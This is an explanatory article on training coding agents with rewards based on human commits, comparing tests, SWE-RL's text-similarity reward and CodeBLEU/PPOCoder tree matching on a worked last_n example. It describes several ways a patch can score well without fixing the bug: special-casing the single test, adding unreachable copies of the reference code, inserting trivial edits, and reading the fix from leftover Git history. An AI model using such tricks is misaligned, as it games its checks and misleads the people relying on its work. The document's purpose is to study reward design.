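# Comparing agent-written code with human commits: functional tests, syntax-tree matching and embedding similarity as training rewards

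## Why a developer's commit is used to grade a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model with tools for searching a software project, editing its files and, in most set-ups, running its code. AI developers train such agents partly by having them practise on tasks from the history of real projects. The agent writes a change and gets a score, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One easily obtained source for the score is the change that a human programmer made for the same task.

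Programmers keep a project in a repository, which holds its files and their full history, recorded as a series of commits. *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (2026), a post from WIPO, the UN's intellectual-property agency, defines a commit as "a saved version of changes made to a digital project". Each commit points to its parent, the version before it. A patch is the change itself, written as a list of added and removed lines. On the hosting site GitHub, a developer proposes commits by opening a pull request, and a maintainer, someone with authority over the project, merges it or turns it down. Many pull requests answer an issue, which is a bug report or a request in plain language.

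The change that the developer committed is the reference patch. The agent's own attempt at the same task is the candidate patch.

### Rewinding the repository

A commit that fixed a bug can become an exercise with a known answer. The agent starts from the parent commit, which still contains the bug, and receives the text of the issue but not the developer's fix. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) represents such a task as $(R, b, d, \mathcal{U})$: the repository, the base commit to start from, the problem description, and the unit tests that a correct fix must pass.

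In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained a model to produce patches that resemble the developer's. A pull request often contains several commits, and the project's main branch may change while the developer is working, so they start from the merge base, the last commit that the developer's branch shares with the main branch. Their reference patch is everything that changed between that commit and the end of the pull request.

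A pull request also tends to mix the repair with new tests for it. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to separate the two. The source-code part can then serve as the reference patch, and the other part supplies functional tests, which run the changed code and check its output. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the developer's change and pass after it, so they detect whether the bug is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after, so they detect whether a patch breaks code that worked. Each of the 495 repository tasks in *SoL-Pi* (2026) has a test confirmed to fail on the old code and pass with the accepted patch. Grading by tests therefore also depends on the developer's commit, because the reference patch is used to confirm that a test can distinguish broken code from repaired code.

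The agent must not be able to see the developer's fix. A repository reset to its state before the fix may still contain the later commits in its Git history, where a single command would print the fix. The KwaiKAT Team (2026) therefore delete the history and commit metadata before the agent starts, as described in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*. They also apply the dependency updates from the developer's change in advance, when these are not part of the programming problem, so that the agent spends its effort on the code.

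Systems differ considerably in how much they show the agent. Wei and colleagues put the full relevant files into the prompt and request all the edits at once. In early experiments, they included only the files that the developer had modified, and the model learned to edit every file it was shown, so they added related files that needed no change. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) start the agent with only the issue text and let it search, edit and run commands over many turns.

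The issue text is the weak part of this method, because whoever filed the bug report did not know what the fix would look like. The KwaiKAT Team found that raw issue and pull-request text was often vague or inconsistent with the change the maintainers merged, so they generate new task descriptions from the reference patch and the tests. Without a step like this, an agent can lose marks over a detail that its instructions left out.

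### What the score does in training

In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt, some procedure assigns it a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward attempts more probable. Nobody has to show the model how to reach a good answer, but it learns only what the reward measures.

Several of the systems here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from the 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*, or a close variant of it. The model makes a group of $G$ attempts at one task, and each attempt gets a reward $r_i$. Its advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

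$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \delta}$$

The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. If one attempt out of four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempt then gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58.

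Under this formula, the absolute size of the rewards hardly matters. Rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 (ignoring $\delta$), and rewards of 0.62, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.58 give the same ones. If a similarity measure scores a wrong patch at 0.62 and the right one at 0.58, this small difference pushes the model towards the wrong patch as hard as scores of 0.9 and 0.3 would. A measure that correlates decently with correctness across thousands of unrelated patches can therefore still do harm if it ranks attempts at the *same* task badly.

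The other consequence is that when all attempts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Golubev and colleagues, who sample ten attempts per task and give a base reward of 1 only if the patch passes the whole test suite, drop such cases. The computation spent on a hard task is therefore wasted if all ten attempts fail with the same reward. Similarity scores seldom tie, so the model can still learn from tasks where test results don't distinguish between attempts, though not necessarily the right thing.

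### The case for grading against the commit

Merged changes are plentiful. Developers merged 43.2 million pull requests in an average month of 2025, according to GitHub's *Octoverse*. GitHub counted nearly 1 billion commits that year and WIPO counted close to 5 billion, evidently using different definitions, but either number is far more than anyone trains on. Wei and colleagues collected 24 million merged pull requests from events between 2015 and August 2024. After removing changes by bots, empty changes, huge data uploads and changes that only updated version numbers, they had about 11 million left.

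Each of those changes also carries a judgement, since a maintainer accepted it into a working project. The trainer gets that judgement for free and doesn't have to hire programmers to mark the agent's output. Programmers couldn't keep up with reinforcement learning anyway, since the training run of Wei and colleagues scored 512 attempts at every step for 1,600 steps.

Tests share these advantages where they exist, but they require running the code, which is the main argument for comparing patches directly. A test for a real project runs only if the right versions of the language, libraries and build tools are in place, and these vary between projects and change from year to year within the same project. The usual solution is a Docker container, a sealed package holding one repository snapshot with everything it needs. According to Sun and colleagues, many repositories never build reliably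 inside one, and storing and distributing thousands of container images is also a burden, especially for university groups.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on a family of Nvidia models, that running and managing so many containers limited earlier work to about 10,000 distinct tasks. They chose a reward that compares the candidate patch with the human one without running any code. Execution takes time as well as storage, even for simple code. When the same project trained on competition problems, whose programs are self-contained, checking one batch (128 problems with eight attempts each) took 1,172 seconds before the team reorganised the process and 416 seconds afterwards.

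Preparing the environments was long manual work. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) compares it to a sales funnel, in which each stage from raw GitHub data to finished training run loses part of the pool. The KwaiKAT Team's automated construction succeeded for 16.5% of repositories at first and for 57.2% after the team added templates and a library of configurations that had worked before. A build script can also finish without error but never run the intended tests, so the team accepts an environment only if more than 90% of the expected tests are detected and their outcomes repeat from run to run. Golubev and colleagues ran their tests 50 times to remove those with unstable results. This and other filters reduced a public set of 21,336 tasks to 7,249.

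The figure of 10,000 is no longer the upper limit, though. The KwaiKAT Team reports more than 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages, and Chen and colleagues built 807,693 from over 52,000 repositories. In their method, an agent builds the environments. It writes a test script, switches the repository between its broken and repaired states, and revises the script until it fails on the broken state and passes on the repaired one. In a separate check, the same language model rejects scripts that only search the source text for the expected fix.

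Building this set was expensive because Chen and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, trained a special model and gave every build its own cloud machine. They started from 33.3 million pull requests, immediately discarded those that were very large or had no tests, and ended up with about 2.4% of the pool. A reward that only compares patches can use changes without tests. That is still an advantage, but it is easy to overrate. Golubev and colleagues used reinforcement learning on only those 7,249 tasks, and their model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 human-checked GitHub issues, rose from about 20% to 39%. More tasks are useful, but a large gain doesn't require 11 million of them, and adding tasks doesn't improve a bad reward.

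### Where the measures belong among rewards

Three common methods compare a candidate patch with the reference patch without running either. One is text similarity, the share of characters or tokens (words, names and symbols) that the two patches have in common, in the same order.

A syntax-tree match compares the structure of two pieces of code. Before a computer runs a program, it turns the text into a tree that leaves out spacing and comments. The tree for `return a + b` has a return statement at the top, an addition below it, and the two names below the addition. The match score is the share of the reference code's subtrees that also occur in the candidate's code.

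An embedding is a vector, often several hundred numbers long, that a neural network computes for a piece of code. The network is trained on large amounts of text or code to give similar vectors to pieces that occur in similar surroundings. Embedding similarity is the closeness of two such vectors, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them. It is meant to detect when two differently written pieces of code do the same thing.

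*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers published up to the end of 2025, sorts rewards into three families. Tool-grounded rewards come from an external check such as a compiler or a test run, and include functional tests. Reference-based proxies compare the output with a known good answer, and include text, tree and embedding similarity. Learned evaluators are models trained to judge quality. The families overlap somewhat. A text or tree comparison is a fixed formula that gives the same result every time, whereas an embedding score depends on which network computed it, and so has some of the uncertainty of a learned evaluator. The reward of Wang and colleagues, in which a language model judges whether two patches are equivalent, is arguably as much a learned evaluator as a comparison with a reference.

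Masud and colleagues recommend tests as the main reward for repairing issues in whole repositories, wherever tests exist, with similarity in a supporting role. A proxy such as similarity gives denser feedback, they argue, but can diverge from what the code does. They would not count a high similarity score as any evidence of correctness.

### One bug and four candidate fixes

The Python function `last_n(items, n)` should return the last `n` items of a list.

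```python
def last_n(items, n):
    return items[-n:]
```

A negative index in Python counts from the end, so `items[-2:]` means "from the second-last item onwards". The trouble is zero. Python's documentation, as Bethard (2005), in *sequence slicing documentation*, quotes it, warns that "-0 is still 0". With `n` equal to 0 the function therefore returns everything from position 0 onwards, the whole list, where it should return an empty one. The developer's fix, the reference patch, inserts two lines before the old return:

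```diff
 def last_n(items, n):
+    if n == 0:
+        return []
     return items[-n:]
```

Suppose the same commit adds one fail-to-pass test, which calls `last_n([1, 2, 3], 0)` and expects `[]`. An agent that starts from the old code might produce any of these four function bodies:

```python
# the rewrite
return items[max(len(items) - n, 0):]

# the near-copy
if n == 1:
    return []
return items[-n:]

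# the special case
if n == 0 and len(items) == 3:
    return []
return items[-n:]

# the unchanged code
return items[-n:]
```

Their true behaviour is easy to work out by hand:

| Call | Correct result | Rewrite | Near-copy | Special case | Unchanged code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `last_n([1, 2, 3], 0)` | `[]` | `[]` | `[1, 2, 3]` | `[]` | `[1, 2, 3]` |
| `last_n([1, 2, 3, 4], 0)` | `[]` | `[]` | `[1, 2, 3, 4]` | `[1, 2, 3, 4]` | `[1, 2, 3, 4]` |
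| `last_n([1, 2, 3], 1)` | `[3]` | `[3]` | `[]` | `[3]` | `[3]` |
| `last_n([1, 2, 3], 2)` | `[2, 3]` | `[2, 3]` | `[2, 3]` | `[2, 3]` | `[2, 3]` |
| `last_n([1, 2, 3], 5)` | `[1, 2, 3]` | `[1, 2, 3]` | `[1, 2, 3]` | `[1, 2, 3]` | `[1, 2, 3]` |

Only the rewrite is correct. It starts at the position given by the list's length minus `n`, or at 0 if `n` is larger than the list. When `n` is 0, it starts just past the final item and returns an empty list. For every list and every `n` of zero or more, it gives the same result as the reference patch, although the two share little wording. For negative `n`, the reference patch drops items from the front while the rewrite returns an empty list, but "the last minus two items" has no correct answer, and the bug report did not mention this case.

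The near-copy differs from the reference patch by one character and is the worst of the four. It leaves the original bug in place and adds a second one, since a request for the last item now returns nothing. The special case repairs the function for lists of three items, the length used in the test, and leaves it broken for all other non-empty lists. It gives the right result slightly more often than the unchanged code, but a maintainer would probably prefer no fix to this one, because the only test for the bug now passes while the bug remains.

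## Text similarity as the reward: SWE-RL

Text similarity is the simplest way to compare two patches without running them. Meta's SWE-RL (Wei et al., released in February 2025 and presented at NeurIPS later that year) used it as the reward for a large training run. The formula is short enough to work out by hand, so it is easy to check which patches it favours. More elaborate measures are worth using only if they improve on it.

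### From pull requests to a score

The pull requests in the collection came from 4.6 million repositories. Roughly 11 million pull requests passed the filters, and from these Wei and colleagues selected only those that fixed a bug and had a linked issue describing it for reinforcement learning, since the model needs a problem statement to work from.

Each training step's 512 attempts covered 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each. Over 1,600 steps, that comes to 819,200 attempts at no more than 51,200 problems, less than half a percent of the 11 million. *Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trains agents with unit tests, credits SWE-RL with 11 million training instances and contrasts this with its own 817. SWE-RL did train on more problems, but the difference is much smaller than 11 million against 817.

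The model first writes out its reasoning and then its edits. Each edit names a file, quotes the lines to replace and gives the new lines. A program can apply the edit only if the quoted lines occur in the file character for character, which is harder than it sounds when the file is long. The edits then go into a standard patch format, and the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the answer breaks the format} \\ \text{ratio}(\text{candidate patch}, \text{reference patch}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

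where the ratio is a number from 0 to 1. Any well-formatted patch, however bad, therefore beats every badly formatted answer by at least a full point. The reasoning gets no score of its own. Wei and colleagues describe their method as letting the model recover a developer's reasoning, but the reward depends only on the patch at the end of it.

The released code contains three versions of the reward, and Wei and colleagues say their paper uses the one for quoted-and-replaced lines. It takes the original files, the same files after the developer's change, and the model's raw answer. In their toy example, the developer and the model add the same type annotations to a function called `sort_list`, and the reward is 1.0. They warn that they reorganised the code before releasing it, so it may differ from their internal version.

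SWE-RL therefore compares the two changes rather than the finished files. This is sensible because, if a fix alters two lines of a 500-line file, the finished files would be almost identical whatever the model wrote in those lines, and every attempt would score close to 1.

### How the ratio counts

The ratio comes from `SequenceMatcher`, a class in Python's *difflib*, a standard module for comparing texts and other sequences. Its definition is

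$$\text{ratio} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $T$ is the total number of characters in both texts and $M$ is the number of characters that match. Each match uses up one character in either text, hence the factor of 2, and identical texts score 1.

To find $M$, the program looks for the longest unbroken run of characters that occurs in both texts. It then repeats the search separately on the text to the left of that run and the text to the right, and continues until nothing more matches. $M$ is the total length of all the runs.

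Text before a matched run in one patch can't match text after it in the other, so order affects the score a good deal. Suppose the developer adds a function of 60 characters followed by one of 40, and the candidate contains the same two functions in reverse order. The longer function matches. The shorter one comes after it in one patch and before it in the other, so it adds nothing to the score (assuming the functions have no text in common). The score is 120/200, or 0.6, even though the code would behave identically in most programs.

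The result can even depend on which text comes first. Python's documentation gives the example of "tide" and "diet", which have no run of two letters in common, so the program starts from the earliest matching letter in the first word. With "tide" first, that letter is "t". It is the last letter of "diet", so nothing remains to its right to match, and the ratio is 2/8, or 0.25. With "diet" first, the program starts from "d" and can also match the "e" after it, so the ratio is 0.5.

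In their summary of SWE-RL, Da and colleagues mistakenly call this measure cosine similarity. The same pair of words shows the difference. If each word became a vector of its letter counts, "tide" and "diet" would have the same vector and a cosine of 1. SWE-RL's reward uses no vectors, and a reader who relied on that summary might wrongly think that somebody had already tried embedding similarity at this scale.

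By default, `SequenceMatcher` also treats some characters as junk in sequences of 200 or more characters. A character is junk if its repeats make up more than 1% of the total, and it then counts only where it adjoins a match of rarer characters. The rule makes sense for comparing files line by line, where a very frequent line is probably blank, but in a patch of a thousand characters it would treat the space and most of the common letters as junk. A programmer can turn it off, so the setting is worth checking when computing rewards this way. In Python's issue tracker (2022), a user who had left it at the default reported a ratio of 0.008 that looked wrong to him. Tim Peters, the module's author, answered that the class looks for the longest contiguous match.

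### Scoring the four candidates

The fixes for `last_n` are too short for the junk rule to apply. The reference patch adds two lines with 33 characters, counting spaces and line ends:

```python
    if n == 0:
        return []
```

The near-copy also adds 33 characters, and 32 of them match because only the digit differs, so it scores 64/66, or 0.97. The special case adds 53 characters, which include all 33 of the developer's in the right order, so it scores 66/86, or 0.77. It loses points only for the extra condition that limits the fix to lists of three items.

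The rewrite, the only correct candidate, adds one line of 42 characters. Fourteen of them match: four spaces of indentation, the word `return` and the space after it, an opening bracket, and a closing bracket with the line end. The score is 28/75, or 0.37, and none of the matching text is related to the repair.

These figures count only the lines that each patch adds. A patch in the common "unified" format also includes deleted lines and, by default, up to three unchanged lines on either side of the change, to show where it belongs. Counting those lines, along with the marker at the start of each, raises every score but leaves the order as it was:

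| Candidate | Correct? | Added lines only | Whole patch with unchanged lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | No | 64/66 = 0.97 | 160/162 = 0.99 |
| Special case | Only for lists of three | 66/86 = 0.77 | 162/182 = 0.89 |
| Rewrite | Yes | 28/75 = 0.37 | 90/170 = 0.53 |
| Unchanged code | No | 0 | 0 |

The rewrite scores higher in the last column only because of old code. The matching text is the first line of the function and the old `return` statement, which the developer kept and the rewrite deletes.

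Unchanged lines can also give a useless patch a high score. Suppose the agent only inserts the comment `# fix` above the `return` statement. On added lines alone, this patch scores 0.28, below the rewrite. On the whole patch, it scores 0.77, above the rewrite's 0.53, because it edits the right place and leaves the surrounding lines unchanged. This fix is so small that unchanged lines make up more than half of the reference patch. The effect would be weaker on a longer fix.

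Comparing whole lines would not favor the correct answer either. The near-copy and the special case each share one added line with the reference and get 0.5, while the rewrite gets 0.

In a GRPO group of just the near-copy and the rewrite, the rewards of 0.97 and 0.37 have a mean of 0.67, so the near-copy gets an advantage of +1 and the rewrite −1. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the near-copy, which leaves the bug in place and adds another, and less likely to produce the rewrite, which works. With all four candidates in the group, the advantages are 1.19 for the near-copy, 0.64 for the special case, −0.41 for the rewrite and −1.42 for the unchanged code, and only the last of these pushes the model in the right direction.

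### What the trained model could do

The method worked better than that example suggests. The trained model, Llama3-SWE-RL-70B, solved 41.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which Wei and colleagues believed to be the best published result for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. In a comparison that Da and colleagues compiled in 2025, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 50.8%. These figures are now dated, and the benchmark is much less well regarded than it was.

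The 41.0% result depends on how patches were selected as well as on the similarity reward. Wei and colleagues ran the model in a pipeline called Agentless Mini, where it locates the relevant files, writes multiple candidate patches, and writes tests that reproduce the reported bug. The pipeline then runs these tests to help choose a patch, so the result relied on running code even though training did not. Selecting among candidates can add several percentage points. When Da and colleagues used a separate scoring model to choose among 32 patches from their own agent, the agent's score rose from 22.4% to 27.8%.

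A second experiment gave the model the files that needed changing and asked only for the repair, which is closer to what the reward trained. Wei and colleagues report that their model scored 34.8% on this test, compared with 5.4% for the Llama model they started from. The same Llama model reached 29.6% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the answers in worked examples instead of training it on scores for its own attempts.

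A large part of the rise from 5.4% to 34.8% comes from better formatting. The starting model produced a correctly formatted edit for 61 of the 500 problems (12.2%), and the trained model did so for 478 (95.6%). An edit in the wrong format can't solve a problem, however good the idea behind it. Of the problems with correctly formatted edits, the starting model solved 27 (44%) and the trained model solved 174 (36%).

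At least part of the 29-point gain came from learning the format rather than from improved skill at fixing bugs, but these figures don't show how much. The 61 problems were probably easier than average, since short files and small changes are easier both to quote exactly and to repair. The figures therefore aren't enough to conclude that the starting model was the better programmer, or that training taught it only the format.

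The advantage formula raises the same suspicion about early training. If the model starts with a format accuracy of about 12%, roughly two of the 16 attempts at a problem will have a valid format. If those two are the near-copy and the rewrite, and the other 14 get a reward of −1, the near-copy's advantage is 3.13, the rewrite's is 2.07, and each failure's is −0.37. Training strongly reinforces *both* patches, including the correct one, because nearly all the attempts in the group failed. The preference for the near-copy becomes harmful only later, when most attempts have a valid format and the group's mean has risen above the rewrite's score.

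Supervised fine-tuning is a fairer baseline, since its worked examples also teach the format. The lead over that model is 5.2 percentage points, or 26 problems out of 500. Treated as a difference between independent samples, this is a little under two standard errors, which is suggestive but could still be partly luck. The models also differ in both training method and what they learned from, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

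The exact-match ablation isolates the effect of the reward better. (An ablation changes or removes one component of a system to measure its contribution.) Wei and colleagues trained another model in which a patch received a positive reward only if it was identical to the developer's, and a badly formatted answer still received −1. The average reward rose to about zero and stayed there. A model that formatted every answer correctly but never reproduced the developer's patch would average exactly zero, so nearly all the visible progress was in formatting. After training, this model formatted its answers about as accurately as the one trained on similarity but repaired fewer bugs.

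The difference between those two models is the best evidence that partial credit for similar text taught the model something about repair. But exact match is a weak baseline. Developers' patches vary so much that an attempt almost never matches one exactly, and a group in which all 16 attempts score 0 gives the model nothing to learn from. The comparison doesn't show how similarity would do against a reward that gave full credit to every correct patch.

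### Whether a biased reward can still teach

Wei and colleagues acknowledge the main problem, which is that their reward compares sequences of characters rather than what the patches do. This may discourage the model from exploring different solutions that work equally well. The running example suggests the problem is more serious, because the reward penalizes the rewrite for being different and also favors an incorrect patch over it.

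This objection is weaker across a whole training set. The model trains on tens of thousands of bugs, and most wrong patches look nothing like the near-copy. They edit the wrong function, misread the issue or change far too much, so they usually share less text with the developer's patch than a correct one does. Developers' personal habits should also matter less than a single example suggests. One developer writes an early `return` and another rewrites the expression, but the issue text doesn't indicate which to expect, so the model can't increase its expected reward by guessing. It can predict from the issue and the code where the fix belongs and which of the project's own functions it should call. A model that maximises its expected similarity would then tend towards the patch that a typical developer would write, and most merged patches work.

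GRPO ignores the absolute size of the rewards, so the near-copy can also get the full penalty for its wrong digit. If the only other patch in the group is an exact copy of the developer's, the near-copy has an advantage of −1 even though it scores 0.97.

That protection works only if every attempt in the group is written in the developer's style. If the rewrite is added as a third attempt, the advantages become 0.76 for the exact copy, 0.65 for the near-copy and −1.41 for the rewrite. The wrong digit now lowers the near-copy's advantage by only 0.11 relative to the exact copy, while the rewrite is penalized heavily for looking different, even though it is correct. With 16 attempts per problem, groups with mixed styles are presumably common.

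The reply also works better for noise than for bias. Differences in style vary from problem to problem and may cancel out over many of them. But in almost any program, a few characters can decide whether the code is right, such as `<` instead of `<=`, a minus sign, or the word `not`. The ratio gives these characters the same weight as letters in a variable name on every task, so more data won't average the bias out. A model trained this way would probably become good at finding where a fix belongs and what form it usually takes, but would get a much weaker training signal about the details.

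Length also has a consistent effect on the score. The matching characters can't outnumber those in the shorter patch, so a candidate twice as long as the reference can score at most 2/3, even if it contains the reference word for word. A model therefore loses reward for adding a helpful comment or handling a case the developer overlooked, though the penalty probably also keeps patches short, which maintainers often like.

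*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) argues for scores finer than pass or fail, because tests often can't distinguish between two successful attempts or two failed ones, while a model that grades attempts without running them can. The exact-match ablation supports the narrower point that a reward that hardly ever varies harms training. But *SWE-RM* proposes a trained reward model, not text similarity, and finer scores help only if the distinctions they make are the right ones. If an exact copy and the rewrite are in the same group, both are correct, and the gap of 0.63 between their text-similarity scores trains the model to prefer one style over another. If the near-copy and the unchanged code are in the same group, both leave the bug in place, and the gap of 0.97 favours the near-copy, which does more damage.

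Results outside bug fixing support the reply. Wei and colleagues found that their model also improved on five kinds of task it had not trained on, including mathematics and general language understanding, while the supervised model got worse on average. Copying developers' habits can't explain the improvement in mathematics, but practice at reasoning before answering might, and so might stricter adherence to the answer formats that such benchmarks require.

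The reply seems right about early training but doubtful about later training. While many attempts break the format or edit the wrong place, almost any comparison with the developer's patch will help the model improve. As it improves, more of its attempts will be reasonable patches that differ in wording or in one decisive detail, and text similarity is worst at ranking these. The starting model in SWE-RL failed to format seven out of eight answers correctly, so even a crude reward could help it a lot. Such a reward would help an agent much less if it already solves most of its tasks, and training could undo more of its correct behaviour.

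## Syntax-tree matching: CodeBLEU and PPOCoder

Comparing syntax trees partly solves the problem with text similarity, because renaming a variable or moving a line break doesn't change the tree. But the usual tree comparison also ignores details that determine whether code works, and it ranks the `last_n` candidates even worse than text similarity did.

### From code to subtrees

A parser splits code into tokens and groups them, by the grammar of the language, into expressions, statements and functions. For the repaired `last_n`, the resulting tree looks like this, slightly simplified:

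```
function
├─ name
├─ parameters
│  ├─ name
│  └─ name
└─ block
   ├─ if
   │  ├─ comparison
   │  │  ├─ name
   │  │  └─ number
   │  └─ block
   │     └─ return
   │        └─ empty list
   └─ return
      └─ subscript
         ├─ name
         └─ slice
            └─ minus
               └─ name
```

Eleven of these nodes have something below them, and the other eight are leaves. Each of the eleven, taken together with everything below it, is a subtree. The score is the share of them that also occur in the candidate's tree:

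$$\text{tree match} = \frac{\text{shared subtrees}}{\text{reference subtrees}}$$

A subtree counts as a match only if it is the same all the way down, so one difference deep in the tree prevents every subtree that contains it from matching.

The leaves keep their kind but lose their text, so `n` becomes "name" and `0` becomes "number". *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) justifies this on the grounds that only the structure is of interest and naming is unimportant. That is fair for names, since a program works equally well with `n` or `count`. But constants are lost too, and changing a 0 to a 1 can break a program. Comparison signs are often lost as well, because common implementations compare the printed form of each subtree from a parser library called tree-sitter, which omits symbols such as `<` and `<=`.

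### The four candidates as trees

| Candidate | Correct? | Tree match |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | No | 11/11 = 1.00 |
| Special case | Only for lists of three | 8/11 = 0.73 |
| Unchanged code | No | 5/11 = 0.45 |
| Rewrite | Yes | 1/11 = 0.09 |

(A real parser would also count the file as a whole and the empty list, which changes the fractions but not the order.)

The near-copy gets the full score because its only mistake is a digit. In the special-case version, the longer condition stops the `if`, the outer block and the function from matching, but the comparison `n == 0` inside the condition and the other subtrees still match. The unchanged code matches the parameter list and the four subtrees of the old `return` line. The rewrite matches only the parameter list.

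The rewrite, the only correct candidate, therefore ranks last, whereas text similarity ranked it above the unchanged code. In a GRPO group of these four candidates, the near-copy would get an advantage of 1.28, the special case 0.47, the unchanged code −0.34 and the rewrite −1.42.

The rewrite scores low because its structure differs from the developer's. The developer handles zero with an `if`, while the rewrite handles it by computing where the slice starts. Comparing the two trees does not show that these have the same effect.

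The unchanged code's score of 5/11 comes from lines that the developer also left alone. If `last_n` had 200 subtrees and the fix affected the same six, the unchanged code would score 194/200, or 0.97.

The formula also doesn't penalize extra code, because its denominator counts only the reference's subtrees. If the scoring program compares whole files, an agent could leave `last_n` broken, add an uncalled function containing the developer's body, and still score 11/11. It could also paste the developer's two lines below the old `return`, where Python never reaches them. That would score 9/11, more than the special case, without fixing the bug. Adding an unreachable copy of the developer's code to the end of the rewrite could raise its score from 1/11 to 9/11.

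Tree matching does have one clear advantage over text comparison. It heavily penalizes an error that changes the code's structure, even if the error is only one character long. If a candidate contains the developer's fix but drops the minus sign from `items[-n:]`, six subtrees change and the score falls to 5/11, whereas comparing the characters of the two functions would give 0.99.

### CodeBLEU

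Ren and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, designed the tree match as one part of a score for evaluating code generators. They started from BLEU, a measure for machine translation. It gives the share of the candidate's short token sequences that also occur in the reference, with a deduction for output that is too short. CodeBLEU adds three other parts:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU} + \beta\,\text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}} + \gamma\,\text{Match}_{\text{ast}} + \delta\,\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$$

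The weighted version of BLEU counts keywords such as `return` five times as much as other tokens. $\text{Match}_{\text{ast}}$ compares abstract syntax trees, and $\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$ compares data flow. The data-flow match links each variable to the source of its value, replaces variable names with numbers in order of appearance, and gives the share of the reference's links that the candidate also has. Microsoft's script for computing the score, *calc code bleu*, weights each part 0.25 by default.

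In one example from the CodeBLEU paper, the candidate for a short Java function has the wrong return type, a wrong variable name, `0.0` instead of `0` and a missing brace. It scores 75.43 on BLEU and 74.91 on the weighted version. It matches 13 of the reference's 21 subtrees (61.90) and two of its three data-flow links (66.67). The average of these four scores is its CodeBLEU score, 69.73. In another example, the candidate is correct and differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable. It scores 75.71 on BLEU and 100 on both the syntax-tree and data-flow matches, and its CodeBLEU score is 88.04.

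Ren and colleagues added data flow to CodeBLEU because the tree match can miss a wrong variable. In their example, the function should return `y`, but a candidate that returns `x` still scores a perfect 100 on the tree match and 95.47 on BLEU.

The CodeBLEU paper tested the score against ratings from ten programmers, who graded the output of several systems from 1 to 5 on three tasks, including repairing buggy Java functions. It reports that CodeBLEU correlates better with these ratings than BLEU or exact match does. This supports using CodeBLEU to compare systems on average, but a training reward has to score individual outputs, which is harder. The ratings also reflect the programmers' opinions rather than whether the code ran correctly.

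### PPOCoder's reward

*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain et al., 2023) turned two of CodeBLEU's four parts into a training reward. Its system, PPOCoder, trains CodeT5, a code model with at most 770 million parameters, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method GRPO is derived from. PPO uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the average reward of a group of attempts.

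The model produces a program token by token, and most of the reward arrives with the last token:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} R_{cs} + R_{ast} + R_{dfg} - \beta R_{kl} & \text{at the last token} \\ -\beta R_{kl} & \text{at every earlier token} \end{cases}$$

$R_{cs}$ is the compiler signal. When tests exist, it is +1 if the program passes all of them, −0.3 if it fails any, −0.6 if it crashes and −1 if it does not compile. Without tests, it is +1 if the program compiles and −1 if it doesn't.

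$R_{ast}$ is the tree match and $R_{dfg}$ is the data-flow match. $R_{kl}$ is a penalty for drifting from the original model. At each token, it is approximately the token's log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the original. The penalty grows if the model in training assigns high probability to tokens that were unlikely under the original. Shojaee and colleagues set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, depending on the task.

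They trained on whole functions and programs rather than patches to repositories, but the formula is easy to apply to `last_n`. The reference has five data-flow entries: the two parameters, the `n` in the condition, and the `items` and `n` in the last line. The near-copy and the special case have all five. The unchanged code lacks the `n` in the condition. The rewrite uses `items` twice and `n` once after the parameters, where the reference does the opposite, so it also matches four. Leaving out the drift penalty, the totals are:

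| Candidate | Tree | Data flow | Total if the code only has to compile | Total with the one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.70 |
| Special case | 0.73 | 1.00 | 2.73 | 2.73 |
| Unchanged code | 0.45 | 0.80 | 2.25 | 0.95 |
| Rewrite | 0.09 | 0.80 | 1.89 | 1.89 |

With only a compiler check, the correct program still ranks last, because all four compile. Adding the test moves it above the near-copy, but by only 0.19. Passing is worth 1.3 points more than failing, while the tree and data-flow terms together can differ by up to 2. A correct program with an unusual structure can therefore score lower than a wrong one that resembles the reference, even when only the correct one passes the tests.

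### What the tree term contributed

Shojaee and colleagues tested PPOCoder on code completion, translation between programming languages, and writing programs from a description. For completion, they hid the last 25 tokens of Python functions. The share of completed functions that compiled rose from 52.14% to 97.68%, but the share that exactly matched the original barely changed, from 42.61% to 42.63%. The model learned to write valid Python, but there were no tests, so it is unclear how many of the newly valid completions were correct.

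In Java-to-Python translation, the share of compilable output rose from 60.61% to 92.14%, but CodeBLEU rose only from 75.98 to 76.65, even though the reward included two of its four parts. Evidently the model improved without becoming much more like the reference. On a separate set of functions with unit tests, correct translations between C++, Java and Python rose from 31.9% to 56.3%, and compile errors fell from 43.2% to 13.3%. Other failures (crashes, wrong output and timeouts) rose by about five points, so most of the translations that no longer failed to compile must have been correct.

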